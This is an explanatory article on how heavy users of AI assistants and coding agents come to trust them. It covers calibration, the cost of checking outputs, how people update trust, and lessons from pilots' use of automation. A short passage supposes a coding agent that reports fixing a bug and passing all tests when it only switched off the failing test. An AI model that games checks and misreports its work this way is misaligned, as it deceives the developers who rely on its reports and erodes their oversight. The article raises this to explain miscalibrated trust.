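# How experienced users learn when to trust an AI assistant

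## What is a trust model of an AI assistant, and when is it well calibrated?

AI assistants, most of which run on large language models, answer questions, draft documents and write software on request. Much of their output is right, but the wrong output tends to look a lot like the right output, so anyone who works with an assistant every day has to keep deciding what to check. Software developers face this decision more often than most people because many of them now work with coding agents, which are assistants that edit files, run commands and carry out several steps of a job by themselves. A developer who has used an agent for some months might run the tests it writes (small programs that confirm that the main program behaves as it should) and accept them without reading them, but read every line of a database migration, a script that changes the structure of a database with live data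 in it. If a colleague asked why, she might be able to say little more than that migrations are where the agent goes wrong.

Her habit combines trust in the agent with reliance on it. *Trust* is the expectation that the assistant will do a given task well enough, when the user can't be sure that it will. *Reliance* is the behaviour of accepting output, delegating work or acting on an answer, with or without checking it. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*, found that researchers had used "trust" to mean a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. The agent can be a machine or a person. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention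 may or may not lead to an act. An operator can trust an automated system and still not use it, because there isn't time or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

How much a user relies on an agent therefore doesn't by itself show how much she trusts it. The developer may think the agent writes migrations as well as it writes tests, but she might still read the migrations because a bad one can destroy customers' records.

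Her expectation about any one task comes from a larger *trust model*, her working picture of where the assistant succeeds and where it fails. This is a kind of mental model. Designers of computer systems got that term largely from Donald Norman, who wrote in the 1980s about the pictures people form of the machines they operate. Hoefer, in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development* (2025), draws on Norman's point that such a picture has "predictive power" because people run it in their heads to decide what to do next. With ordinary software, the designer knows how the system works and can build an interface that conveys it. Hoefer argues that language models make this much harder. Nobody has a complete account of how the language model works, the same request can bring different answers on different days, and the provider may replace the model while the screen looks the same.

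*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reduces a trust model to a function, *m*: *x* → {T, F}, which takes each input *x* and returns whether the person trusts the AI to get it right. An assistant's *error boundary* separates the inputs it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. In a game that Bansal and colleagues built, the boundary might be "every object that is both blue and square", and a perfect trust model would match it exactly. Real assistants have fuzzier boundaries, so a user's trust model is better thought of as a set of rough probabilities.

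Much of a user's trust model is *tacit*, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's word for knowledge that people act on but can't fully put into words. For example, a person can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to explain how. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of 17 developers who used agents at least weekly, 12 of them daily, reports something similar for coding agents. One participant described a "sense of familiarity" with what the agent gets wrong and what it nearly always gets right, and found it useful in planning work. This is one person's account, and an interview can't establish whether the sense was accurate.

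The picture is also *situated*: it applies to a particular task, codebase or document, tool, model version and level of stakes. In the same interviews, three developers took different views that could each be right for their own work. One, whose code fed into a larger system, read and approved every line. Another, who built prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "run wild". A third proposed reversing the imaginary developer's habit, so that people would take full responsibility for the tests and nobody would have to read the rest of the code if the tests really captured what the product needed.

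Trust in an assistant comes only partly from experience with it. In 2015, Hoff and Bashir proposed dividing trust into three layers. *Dispositional* trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. *Situational* trust varies with circumstances such as workload, risk and the person's confidence in their own ability. *Learned* trust comes from experience with this system or with others that seem like it. Learned trust can mislead users. In Hoefer's small study of a voice-operated calendar, some of the 18 participants spoke in clipped, machine-like phrases because they had learned to do so with Siri and Zoom's transcription, although the calendar handled rambling stories well. For *heavy users*, people who have used an assistant on most working days for months, learned trust should matter most. Lee and See report that a general inclination to trust matters most while a situation is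 still ambiguous, and less as a relationship goes on.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define *calibration* as the match between how much a person trusts automation and how capable it is. Overtrust, which is trust that exceeds capability, leads people to use automation where they shouldn't, while distrust, which is trust that falls short of capability, leads them to leave good automation unused.

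*Resolution* is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. Resolution is poor if an assistant ranges from hopeless to nearly perfect across a user's tasks but the user's trust ranges only from "fairly good" to "good".

Lee and See add two kinds of specificity. With high *functional* specificity, a user trusts particular functions of a system, such as writing tests or doing migrations, rather than the system as a whole. With high *temporal* specificity, the user's trust changes as the system's capability changes from one moment or context to the next. One of the 17 developers had noticed that after half an hour or an hour in a single session, the agent began doing "random things" the developer had never asked for. Trust has some temporal specificity if a user who knows this trusts the agent less late in a session, but none if the user only knows that the agent is good "on the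 whole".

Good calibration on average doesn't imply good resolution. Suppose an assistant does half of someone's tasks correctly 98% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, so it is right 84% of the time overall. A user who expects an 84% chance of success on every task will pass the usual test of calibration over a year of work, because about 84% of the outputs they gave that chance will be right. But this user trusts the assistant equally on tasks it fails 2% of the time and tasks it fails 30% of the time. Their resolution is zero, and they have no basis for choosing which outputs to check.

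### When a check is worth making

How much this matters depends on what checks and errors cost. Let *p* be the chance that an output is right. Assume for now that a check catches every error. The user should then skip the check when

(1 − *p*) × (cost of a missed error) < (cost of checking).

The left side is the user's expected loss from not checking. The loss from a missed error should include only what the user would have avoided by finding it immediately, since correcting the mistake takes work either way. The idea is old in decision theory. *DATUM* (2026), a paper on verifying the spatial reasoning of language models, scores a checking method by adding the costs of automatic verification and human review to the penalty for undetected wrong answers, and cites Chow (1970) and Elkan (2001).

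In the earlier example of an assistant with two kinds of task, suppose a check takes 2 minutes and a missed error loses the user 20 minutes. Skipping the check is then worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × 20 is less than 2, which means when *p*, the probability that the answer is correct, is above 90%. Users decide whether to check based on their own estimate of *p*, but the time they lose depends on its true value.

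| What the user believes | Cost on the 98% tasks | Cost on the 70% tasks | Average per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% everywhere | 2.0 min (checks) | 2.0 min (checks) | 2.0 min |
| 98% and 70% | 0.4 min (skips) | 2.0 min (checks) | 1.2 min |
| 95% everywhere | 0.4 min (skips) | 6.0 min (skips) | 3.2 min |

The user who believes the assistant is right 84% of the time on both kinds of task expects to lose 3.2 minutes by skipping a check, so they check everything. The user who knows how reliability differs between the two kinds saves 40% of the time this takes. The user who believes the assistant is right 95% of the time on both kinds expects to lose only 1 minute by skipping a check, so they check nothing and lose more time than either of the others. This is *complacency*, which means checking automation less than its reliability and the stakes warrant.

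A user's beliefs don't have to be accurate to lead to the right decisions, as long as each falls on the correct side of 90%. A user who puts the two kinds of task at 95% and 40% is wrong about both but still makes every decision correctly. One who puts them at 99% and 92% has some resolution, because the order is right, but skips every check and loses 3.2 minutes as a result.

Resolution saves time only when a missed error would waste between about 7 and 100 minutes. Below that range, even the 70% tasks aren't worth checking, and above it, even the 98% tasks are. This may explain why the developer reads every migration. If a bad one would waste 200 minutes of her team's time, she should read them all, even from an agent that gets 98% of them right, and doing so doesn't show that she has a low opinion of it. Developers do seem to check more when the stakes are higher. In *From Delegation to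 Action Approval* (2026), a survey on working with coding agents, half of the 203 developers required additional human review for high-risk changes.

The weakest assumption is probably that a check catches everything. In the survey behind *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 44.8% of respondents read AI-generated code before running it but expected to miss subtle errors. If a 2-minute check catches only half the errors, it is worth doing only when *p* is below 80%. The user who puts *p* at 84% for every task should stop checking, and loses an average of 3.2 minutes per output. The user who can tell the tasks apart keeps checking the 70% tasks and loses an average of 2.7 minutes. A weaker check reduces the advantage of good resolution in this case but doesn't remove it.

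Users can also choose how thoroughly to check an output. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who makes this choice. A first glance catches the obvious mistakes with little effort, but greater certainty requires recomputing the answer or calling in an expert, which takes increasing effort. If the worker finds an error, the model adds the effort of redoing the task. Users can also decide not to use the output at all. In *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people reading AI-generated content, the simulated reader accepts, verifies or discards each item depending on trust, remaining effort and the stakes, which are set at 0.95 for medicine and 0.20 for casual explanations. When the stakes are set to zero for all content, the simulated reader accepts everything.

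Bansal and colleagues built the value of resolution into the payments of their game. A player earns 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and gets nothing for working out the answer independently. The AI starts out right 80% of the time, so always accepting earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. Never accepting earns zero as well. A player who knew the error boundary perfectly would average 3.2 cents per object, and since the true labels are random there is no skill at the task itself to acquire. All the money is in knowing where the AI fails. (The players had to find that out from feedback, and an update could then move the boundary. Bansal and colleagues measure how much of the old knowledge survives with a *compatibility score*, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.)

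Working engineers describe something like the checking rule without the algebra. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the assistant Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One praised Claude for any job where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort"; another sent throwaway debugging and research code straight to it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier work which found that people rely on an AI more when checking it takes more effort. This is compatible with the engineers' accounts if the two concern different kinds of reliance. People may be more willing to hand over a task when the output will be easy to check, but also more tempted to accept output as it is when checking it would be hard.

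### How studies measure trust

Researchers can't observe an expectation directly. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) lists three common ways to measure trust in studies of programmers: questionnaires, interviews or written answers, and the rate at which programmers accept generated code. Other studies record how people check the assistant's output, or ask people for forecasts and compare these with what happened.

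Questionnaires are the most common tool for measuring trust, but they reveal the least about resolution. A person who answers "4 out of 5" may trust the assistant moderately with everything, or completely with most things and not at all with the rest. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of the methods, criticizes researchers for relying on a few popular scales or making up their own without validating them. It also criticizes rating scales for reducing trust, which varies with context and time, to a single value. This problem is worse when people answer only once, at the end of an experiment, as they did in most existing studies according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021).

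It isn't always clear that the items concern trust, either. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) combined four items into a trust index: whether AI tools make respondents more productive, whether the tools are over-hyped, whether respondents let the tools do more as experience grows, and whether respondents often trust the tools more than themselves. The index rose with use (a correlation of 0.58), but Ververs and colleagues say that the productivity and experience items rise with use almost by definition. None of the four items covers where the tools fail. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how reviewers judge AI-written code changes, is more careful and does not treat its individual survey items as validated measures of trust.

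Acceptance rates are easy to log, but *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* leaves them out because it treats acceptance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude. It adds that when programmers get code from a chat window, it is hard to say what counts as accepting it. A programmer may accept a suggestion while planning to rewrite half of it, or because the code is throwaway. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites a similar caution from Baltes and colleagues, who distinguish trust from trustworthiness and warn against treating acceptance or reliance as a sufficient measure of trust.

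Records of checking come closer to the decision that matters because they can show which outputs a person opened, read or tested, but they don't show why. *Waypoint* (2026) cites evidence gathered over time that, as people see more code changes written by agents, they approve more of them and comment on fewer lines. The reviewers may have learned that the agents were good, become complacent, or had too much code to review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 69% of developers said that agents produce code faster than anyone can review it line by line. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how reliable the code was and how serious a missed error would have been, and few logs contain either.

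A forecast is the only measure that a researcher can score directly. The user states the chance that an output is right before finding out, and over many outputs the researcher can measure calibration and resolution separately. A standard score is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated chance and the result (1 if the output was right, 0 if not), where lower is better. In the worked example, the user who knows the difference between the tasks would score about 0.115, the one who says 84% everywhere 0.134, and the one who says 95% everywhere 0.147. Going from knowing the difference to a flat 84% worsens the score more than going from a flat 84% to a flat 95%. But the first change loses fewer minutes than the second (0.8 against 1.2), because the Brier score doesn't reflect the time lost to errors or where the 90% line falls.

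Many of the judgements that researchers have collected concern something other than whether a given output is right. *Waypoint* cites a study in which experienced open-source developers took longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up, and another in which people writing code with an assistant produced more security holes but rated their code as more secure. The first group misjudged their speed and the second misjudged their finished code, but a person could be badly wrong about either and still know which of the assistant's answers to check. Forecasts also require people to put a number on something they may know only tacitly. The developer with the migrations might say "90%" for everything and still read exactly the right files. For knowledge of that kind, the better test may be to watch what people check when the stakes and the effort of checking are the same across tasks,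 and then see whether the outputs they checked were wrong more often than the ones they didn't.

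## How do people learn where an assistant fails?

People learn where an AI assistant fails by using it, noticing some of its mistakes, and guessing where else it will make them. Long before language models existed, psychologists studied this kind of learning in people who supervised automatic pumps.

### Learning from one outcome after another

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray published an experiment in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports that operators completed 60 trials over three days, including 10 for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump malfunctioned on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

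*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) is a dissertation covering four experiments with a simulated plant. Lee found that a fault affected operators' trust over several trials. According to Lee and See, the largest effect comes immediately and the rest fades exponentially. Trust recovers just as gradually after a temporary fault. If the fault is permanent, trust keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. In Lee's second experiment, trust, self-confidence and individual biases together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers.

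Researchers often model this sort of trust as a running estimate. In a simple version, each outcome moves trust a fixed fraction of the way towards 100% if the automation succeeded, or towards zero if it failed. Suppose the fraction is 10% and trust stands at 95%. One failure lowers it to 85.5%, and about ten successes in a row bring it back to 95%. Old experience fades in this model because every new outcome gets the same weight, however many came before it.

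*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes another kind of model, which takes every past outcome into account. It represents trust as a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely a person thinks each possible success rate is, from 0 to 100%. Two numbers set the curve's shape. In the simplest version, they are counts of successes and failures, including some imaginary outcomes added at the start to represent what the user expected. The user's best estimate of the success rate is the number of successes divided by the total.

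| Tally so far (right / wrong) | Trust now | After one more success | After one more failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 2 | 80% | 81.8% | 72.7% |
| 80 / 20 | 80% | 80.2% | 79.2% |
| 95 / 5 | 95% | 95.0% | 94.1% |

After one failure, a newcomer whose expectation carries the weight of only ten outcomes loses 7 points of trust, while someone who has seen a hundred outcomes loses about 1. The smaller drop is sensible as long as the assistant stays the same, but it makes a heavy user slow to notice if the assistant changes.

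The table also casts some doubt on whether people are biased when failures change their trust more than successes do, as researchers usually say. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* tested 75 people on a memory task over 40 trials. In each trial, they picked which of two pictures they had seen before, got a recommendation from an automated aid, chose again, learned whether their final answer was correct, and rated their trust in the aid. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did, as in Lee and Moray's plant. But in the first row of the table, a failure changes trust four times as much as a success without any bias, because a failure is more surprising to someone who expects success. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. A person who correctly put it at 90% should have changed their trust nine times as much after a failure as after a success.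 To show that people overreact to failures, researchers would need to find a bigger gap than this.

Another result from the memory experiment is better evidence of distortion. When the aid was wrong, people lost more trust in it if their own final answer was also wrong, although the aid had done equally badly either way. People also gained more trust from a correct recommendation when their own first answer had been wrong. This makes some sense, since an aid is most useful when it is right and its user is wrong.

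A true bias against failures would keep a user's trust too low, even after long experience. If the user counted every failure as three, their trust in an assistant that was right 90% of the time would settle at 75%.

There is also evidence that people react too little. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten trials. In each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, saw the AI's answer and the correct one, then estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

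To work out how far participants *should* move, Biswas and colleagues also asked them at the start of each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were correct, and what they would believe if it were wrong. They used the answers to calculate how many outcomes each person's starting tally was worth. For example, if someone starts at 70% and would move to 75% after one correct answer, their starting tally is worth five outcomes, because (3.5 + 1) / (5 + 1) = 75%. The same person should fall to about 58% after a wrong answer. When real answers arrived, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the calculation required (0.52 of the full step, or 0.47 to 0.49 with less strict data screening). Strong initial opinions can't explain this shortfall, because the calculation already allows for them.

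Updating in half-sized steps leaves a large error when an assistant is much worse than expected. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 80% of the time and gives that expectation as much weight as five observed outcomes. The AI then gets only three of ten answers right, as it did on the grammar task. Full updating would lower their estimate to 47%, but half-sized steps would lower it only to 63%, more than twice the true rate.

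### Which failures people can learn to predict

A tally gives only one overall number, so to know *where* an assistant fails, a user also has to work out which features of a task are associated with failure. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy*, using the same game and payments as in their work on backward compatibility. Players gained 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying.

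One worker's log shows the learning in detail. The AI, called Marvin, was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles but still accepted its answers on small blue ones. She lost money on several of those before she learned to override them too. After another mistake on a red one, she began to distrust Marvin's answers on all small circles, whatever their colour, and played perfectly from then on. Most of her mistakes came before round 45.

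Her first rule was too narrow. She could also have made it too broad, for example by overriding Marvin on all small shapes. Similarly, someone who sees a coding agent botch a migration that renames a column can't tell from that one failure whether the agent has trouble with renaming columns, with migrations, or with databases in general.

Workers earned more when one rule described all of Marvin's errors (such as "red and square") than when it took two ("red and square, or small and circle"). They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

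Randomness in Marvin's errors harmed workers' choices the most. In the clean version of the game, Marvin failed on every object that fitted the rule and on no others. When it failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, and still on no others, the share of workers who made the best choice rose over time. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, that share stayed close to 50%.

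The payments may explain some of this. When Marvin was always right outside the rule, accepting its answer there earned 4 cents. When it was wrong 15% of the time, accepting earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent. So workers in that version had a harder pattern to find, and they had only a quarter as much to gain from each object outside the rule compared with overriding everything. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

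Older research on automation also suggests that the consistency of a fault can matter more than its size. Lee and See describe work in which a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large fault that was always the same. People will even rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. However, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared how different patterns of AI errors affect people who work with AI.

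Learning where a language model fails is probably like the hardest version of the game. An agent that often gets migrations wrong will get some right, and it will occasionally write a bad test. As Hoefer points out, patterns are harder to spot when similar requests produce different outputs. But the rules in Bansal and colleagues' game were arbitrary, so nobody could have guessed that small circles would be trouble. A developer has some idea of what makes a migration hard and can start from there, although what is hard for a person may not be hard for the assistant.

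### From one task to another

Since no user can try an assistant on everything, people extrapolate from what they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of people doing this. Participants read a question and estimated the chance that a language model would answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard language model benchmarks and ranged from law and mathematics to puzzles. Participants weren't told which model had produced the answer.

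For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, was unlikely to change anyone's view of whether the model could do arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, on the responses they had collected so far and used it to choose pairs that were more likely to change beliefs. They repeated this process over seven stages.

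People's revisions were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT identified which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simpler method that used only whether the model had answered correctly. BERT's predicted probability of a change in beliefs was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a correct one. People seemed to learn little about how a model would do on harder questions when it got an easy one right, but when it got an easy one wrong, they tended to expect it to fail on the harder ones as well.

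This is a reasonable way to judge a person, since someone who can work out a quantity in economics can almost certainly do basic arithmetic. But Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, answered an economics question correctly and then got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also kept track of which footballer was playing in which position in one puzzle, but failed at another with almost the same wording. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

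Vafa and colleagues argue that these mistakes can make a more capable model worse in use. They scored eight models of the time on how well their answers matched people's expectations. When a person needed to be only 50% sure of a model before using it, GPT-4 came first, scoring 0.569. When the person needed to be 99% sure, so that wrong answers counted for far more, GPT-4 came last, scoring 0.379. They suggest that large models answer enough questions correctly to make people overconfident about the rest.

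The idea is plausible, but the ranking is weak evidence for it. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392, and Vafa and colleagues estimated them from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The expectations also came from BERT's predictions rather than from people who had used those models. The examples of Llama-2's failures are better evidence that people expect a model's abilities to be related in the way a person's are, and that this expectation sometimes misleads them.

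Biswas and colleagues had people use one simulated AI for three kinds of task, in varying order. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. When a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher (4 points in a simpler analysis). Someone who finished the picture questions believing the AI was right 90% of the time would therefore start the next task with an estimate about 18 points higher than someone who finished the grammar task believing it was right 30% of the time.

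Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational, because they set the AI's accuracy on each task separately. That seems too strict. The participants didn't know this, and people have good reason to expect that a new assistant that does one thing well will probably do others well too. Carrying over 30% of an impression might be about right for some assistants, but it is a mistake to carry over the same amount when the tasks have little in common.

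This carry-over can be reconciled with Vafa and colleagues' finding that most answers don't change people's beliefs about other questions. Their participants saw one answer, whereas those in the other experiment had seen ten. If a single failure lowers someone's trust by 6 points on one task, a 30% carry-over lowers it by less than 2 points on the next, and many people wouldn't bother to revise an estimate by so little.

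In the pasteurization plant, by contrast, a fault in one automatic controller didn't reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Lee and See say that how far people separate one function from another depends partly on the information available to them. Each controller did one job, and operators could switch each one to manual separately. An AI assistant uses the same text box for grammar and for travel plans, so users have to distinguish its functions themselves.

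### When does experience produce good intuition?

Users who have worked with an assistant for long enough often stop reasoning about it explicitly and just feel that an answer needs checking. Psychologists have long asked whether such feelings deserve any confidence. Kahneman and Klein addressed the question in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had spent much of his career studying experts with remarkable intuition, such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had spent much of his showing how often intuition goes wrong. They agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, and that it develops only when the environment contains reliable cues to what is going on and people have enough opportunity to learn those cues, which includes getting good feedback.

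Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although they couldn't at first say how. Researchers who questioned them closely about particular cases found real cues, some of them new to the medical literature. Stockbrokers don't meet the first condition, because any public sign that a share was about to rise would already have raised its price.

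AI assistants may meet the first condition, a regular environment, even though their outputs vary. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a regular environment, and a good poker player still loses hands but learns which bets are favourable. Similarly, if an agent fails at 30% of migrations and 2% of tests, the fact that a task is a migration is a reliable cue that failure is more likely, even though most migrations succeed.

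Random variation in results limits how small a difference in reliability anyone can learn. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a user would need to see the results of roughly 25 tasks of each kind to have a good chance of telling a 98% success rate from a 70% one. Telling 98% from 95% would take nearly 600 of each. Someone could easily learn the first difference in a few months of daily use, but probably not the second, even with perfect feedback and memory. The smaller difference can still matter. If missing an error would be 30 times as bad as having to check, an output with a 95% chance of being right is worth checking, but one with a 98% chance isn't.

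Users get uneven feedback on an assistant's mistakes. When code doesn't run, they find out within seconds. But a made-up detail in a well-written summary looks like all the other details, so the reader may never learn it was wrong. A bug may turn up months after an agent wrote the code, when the developer has forgotten which parts the agent wrote and what she asked for, so she fixes it without learning anything about the agent.

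Agents also describe their own work, and a busy user may read the description instead of the work. An agent might report that it fixed a bug and that all the tests pass, when it only switched off the failing test. A user who relies on the report will count this failure as a success.

More experience doesn't correct a user's overestimate of an agent's reliability when some failures look like successes. Suppose an agent does 80% of its tasks correctly, and half of its failures look like successes to the user, so that 90% of tasks appear successful. After 50 tasks the user may suspect that the agent is about 90% reliable, and after 5,000 they will be certain of it, even though the true figure is still 80%.

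Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environments" from the psychologist Robin Hogarth for situations that teach people the wrong lesson. The standard example is an early 20th-century physician who accurately predicted which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by examining patients' tongues, and he infected them because he didn't wash his hands in between.

Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because it often reflects how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is. Fifty reports of success from the same agent are consistent with each other, so they can make a user very confident even if they are weak evidence that the agent succeeded.

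They also argue that most professionals have *fractionated* expertise, meaning that they have real skill in some parts of the job and none in others. Auditors, for example, can be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The same is probably true of people who use AI assistants. A developer should become quite good at predicting when an agent's code will crash, because crashes are quick and obvious. She may never get better at predicting when it will contain a security hole, since most holes stay hidden until someone exploits them. She could still feel equally confident in both judgements.

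### What users miss when they stop checking

In the experiments on memory, grammar and travel plans, participants found out on every trial whether the final answer was right. In ordinary work, a user often finds out only by checking. The number of errors that they discover this way is

errors seen per day = uses per day × share checked × error rate.

Someone who uses an assistant 20 times a day, with a 5% error rate, will see one error a day on average if they check everything. If they check 5% of the outputs, or one a day, they will see one error every 20 working days on average. The table compares this with what they would see if the error rate tripled. These figures hold if a check catches every error and the user picks outputs to check at random.

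| Share checked | Days per error seen, 5% error rate | Days per error seen, 15% error rate | Errors missed per day, 15% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.3 | 2.25 |
| 5% | 20 | 6.7 | 2.85 |
| 0% | never | never | 3 |

The effect on trust depends on how users count the outputs they didn't check. If they leave those outputs out, their estimate of the assistant's reliability will still eventually be right, but it will take longer to get there. But users can easily count an output that caused no visible trouble as a success. A user who does this and checks 5% of outputs will conclude that an assistant with a 5% error rate is right 99.75% of the time. If the error rate triples to 15%, the estimate falls to 99.25%, a drop of only half a point when the assistant has become 10 points less reliable.

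Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted automation, the less they monitored it, and the operators in Lee's fourth experiment more often monitored the automation they didn't trust. Lee and See conclude, consistent with the arithmetic, that trust may keep growing even when automation occasionally fails, because people watch trusted automation less. A user who trusts an assistant enough to stop checking it loses the main source of evidence that could show the trust is misplaced.

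Most people check where they expect trouble, which can make a false belief look true. For example, the developer's agent might produce 19 sets of tests and one migration a day, and fail at 5% of each. If she reads every migration and none of the tests, over 20 days she would find one error in a migration and miss 19 in the tests. Unless some of those come to light in another way, the only error she knows about is in a migration. She may have started reading migrations only because a bad one can do so much damage, but after a year she could sincerely believe that the agent is worse at them.

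Distrust can persist in the same way. Lee and See point out that people rarely use a system they don't trust, so they rarely see it working. They suggest this may be one reason trust in the pasteurization plant didn't fully recover when the automation improved. It might also help explain why early failures do lasting damage to trust, which holds up better when reliability starts high and gets worse than when it starts low and gets better. Hoefer cites research in which people learned early how little voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa could do, and didn't try anything more ambitious after the assistants improved.

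The previous section's rule for when to check compares the time a check takes with the time the user can expect to lose to errors in that one output. It leaves out what the user learns from a check about later outputs. The user in the earlier example believes the assistant is right 95% of the time and so checks nothing, where a check takes 2 minutes and a missed error loses them 20. If the assistant is really right only 80% of the time, they lose an average of 4 minutes on each output instead of the 2 that a check would take. Over 20 outputs a day, they waste an extra 40 minutes, and they may never find out if they don't check.

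Checking one output a day, picked at random, would take this user only about a minute a day more than not checking, if they were right about the 95%. If they were wrong, the checks would correct them, but slowly. Suppose their trust rests on a tally of 95 successes and 5 failures, and the true success rate is 80%. With one check a day, their estimate would take about 50 working days to fall to 90%, the point at which, under the rule, they should start checking everything. If they moved only half as far as they should after each outcome, like the participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, it would take about 200 working days. A user who checked all 20 outputs a day and updated fully would reach 90% in two and a half days.

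## What happened when pilots, drivers and doctors used automation for years?

Airline pilots have flown highly automated aircraft since at least the 1980s, far longer than anyone has used a language model. Tests of pilots suggest that experience makes them good at using the automation but leaves gaps in their understanding of it, which they may not notice. Experience alone may therefore not be enough to show people where a system fails.

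### Pilots and the flight management system

Much of this research concerns the flight management system, a computer that can steer an airliner along a route the pilots have typed in. It has many *modes*, some of which follow the whole programmed route, including climbs and descents, while others only hold a heading or altitude the pilots have set. The system can also change modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches its target altitude, so pilots have to keep track of which mode is active and what it will do next.

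Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, surveyed pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. Of the 887 they contacted, 135 replied. Two-thirds of these agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% that it had modes or features they didn't understand. The more experienced pilots were more confident. Of those with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft, 67% disagreed that there were modes they didn't understand, compared with 28% of those with fewer hours.

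The experienced pilots may simply have known more. Sarter and Woods tested what pilots knew by putting 20 of them in a simulator for a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but most struggled with rarer events.

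For example, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen said they would pull the throttles back and brake, but didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottle, which controls engine power. At that speed, the autothrottle will push the throttles forward again unless it is disconnected. Only four pilots disconnected it straight away, and one of them thought this was just standard procedure. Later in the flight, the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway failed. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display from which the indicator had disappeared.

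Experience did help with some tasks. Nine of the 14 experienced pilots knew what the system would do if they asked for too steep a climb, but none of the six trainees did. Experienced pilots were also better at choosing a method that suited the situation. When they had to follow a radio bearing soon after take-off, 13 of the 14 used a quick control on the panel in front of them. Five of the six trainees preferred a slower method that meant looking down and typing while the aircraft was still low. But Sarter and Woods found major differences between the groups on only three tasks, not including the aborted take-off. With only six trainees, they could easily have missed smaller differences.

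The researchers concluded that pilots, particularly experienced ones, were probably overconfident, because the simulator exposed more problems than the surveys had led them to expect. The comparison is loose because the researchers had deliberately filled the flight with situations that earlier pilots had found difficult, so it should have gone worse than an ordinary day at work. The pilots' own comments are more direct evidence. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

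Sarter and Woods suggest that gaps in pilots' understanding of the automation can survive years of flying because pilots can stick to a few familiar methods and avoid the parts of the system they don't understand. Situations that require other methods are rare, and when one arises, the displays give pilots little help in working out what the automation is doing.

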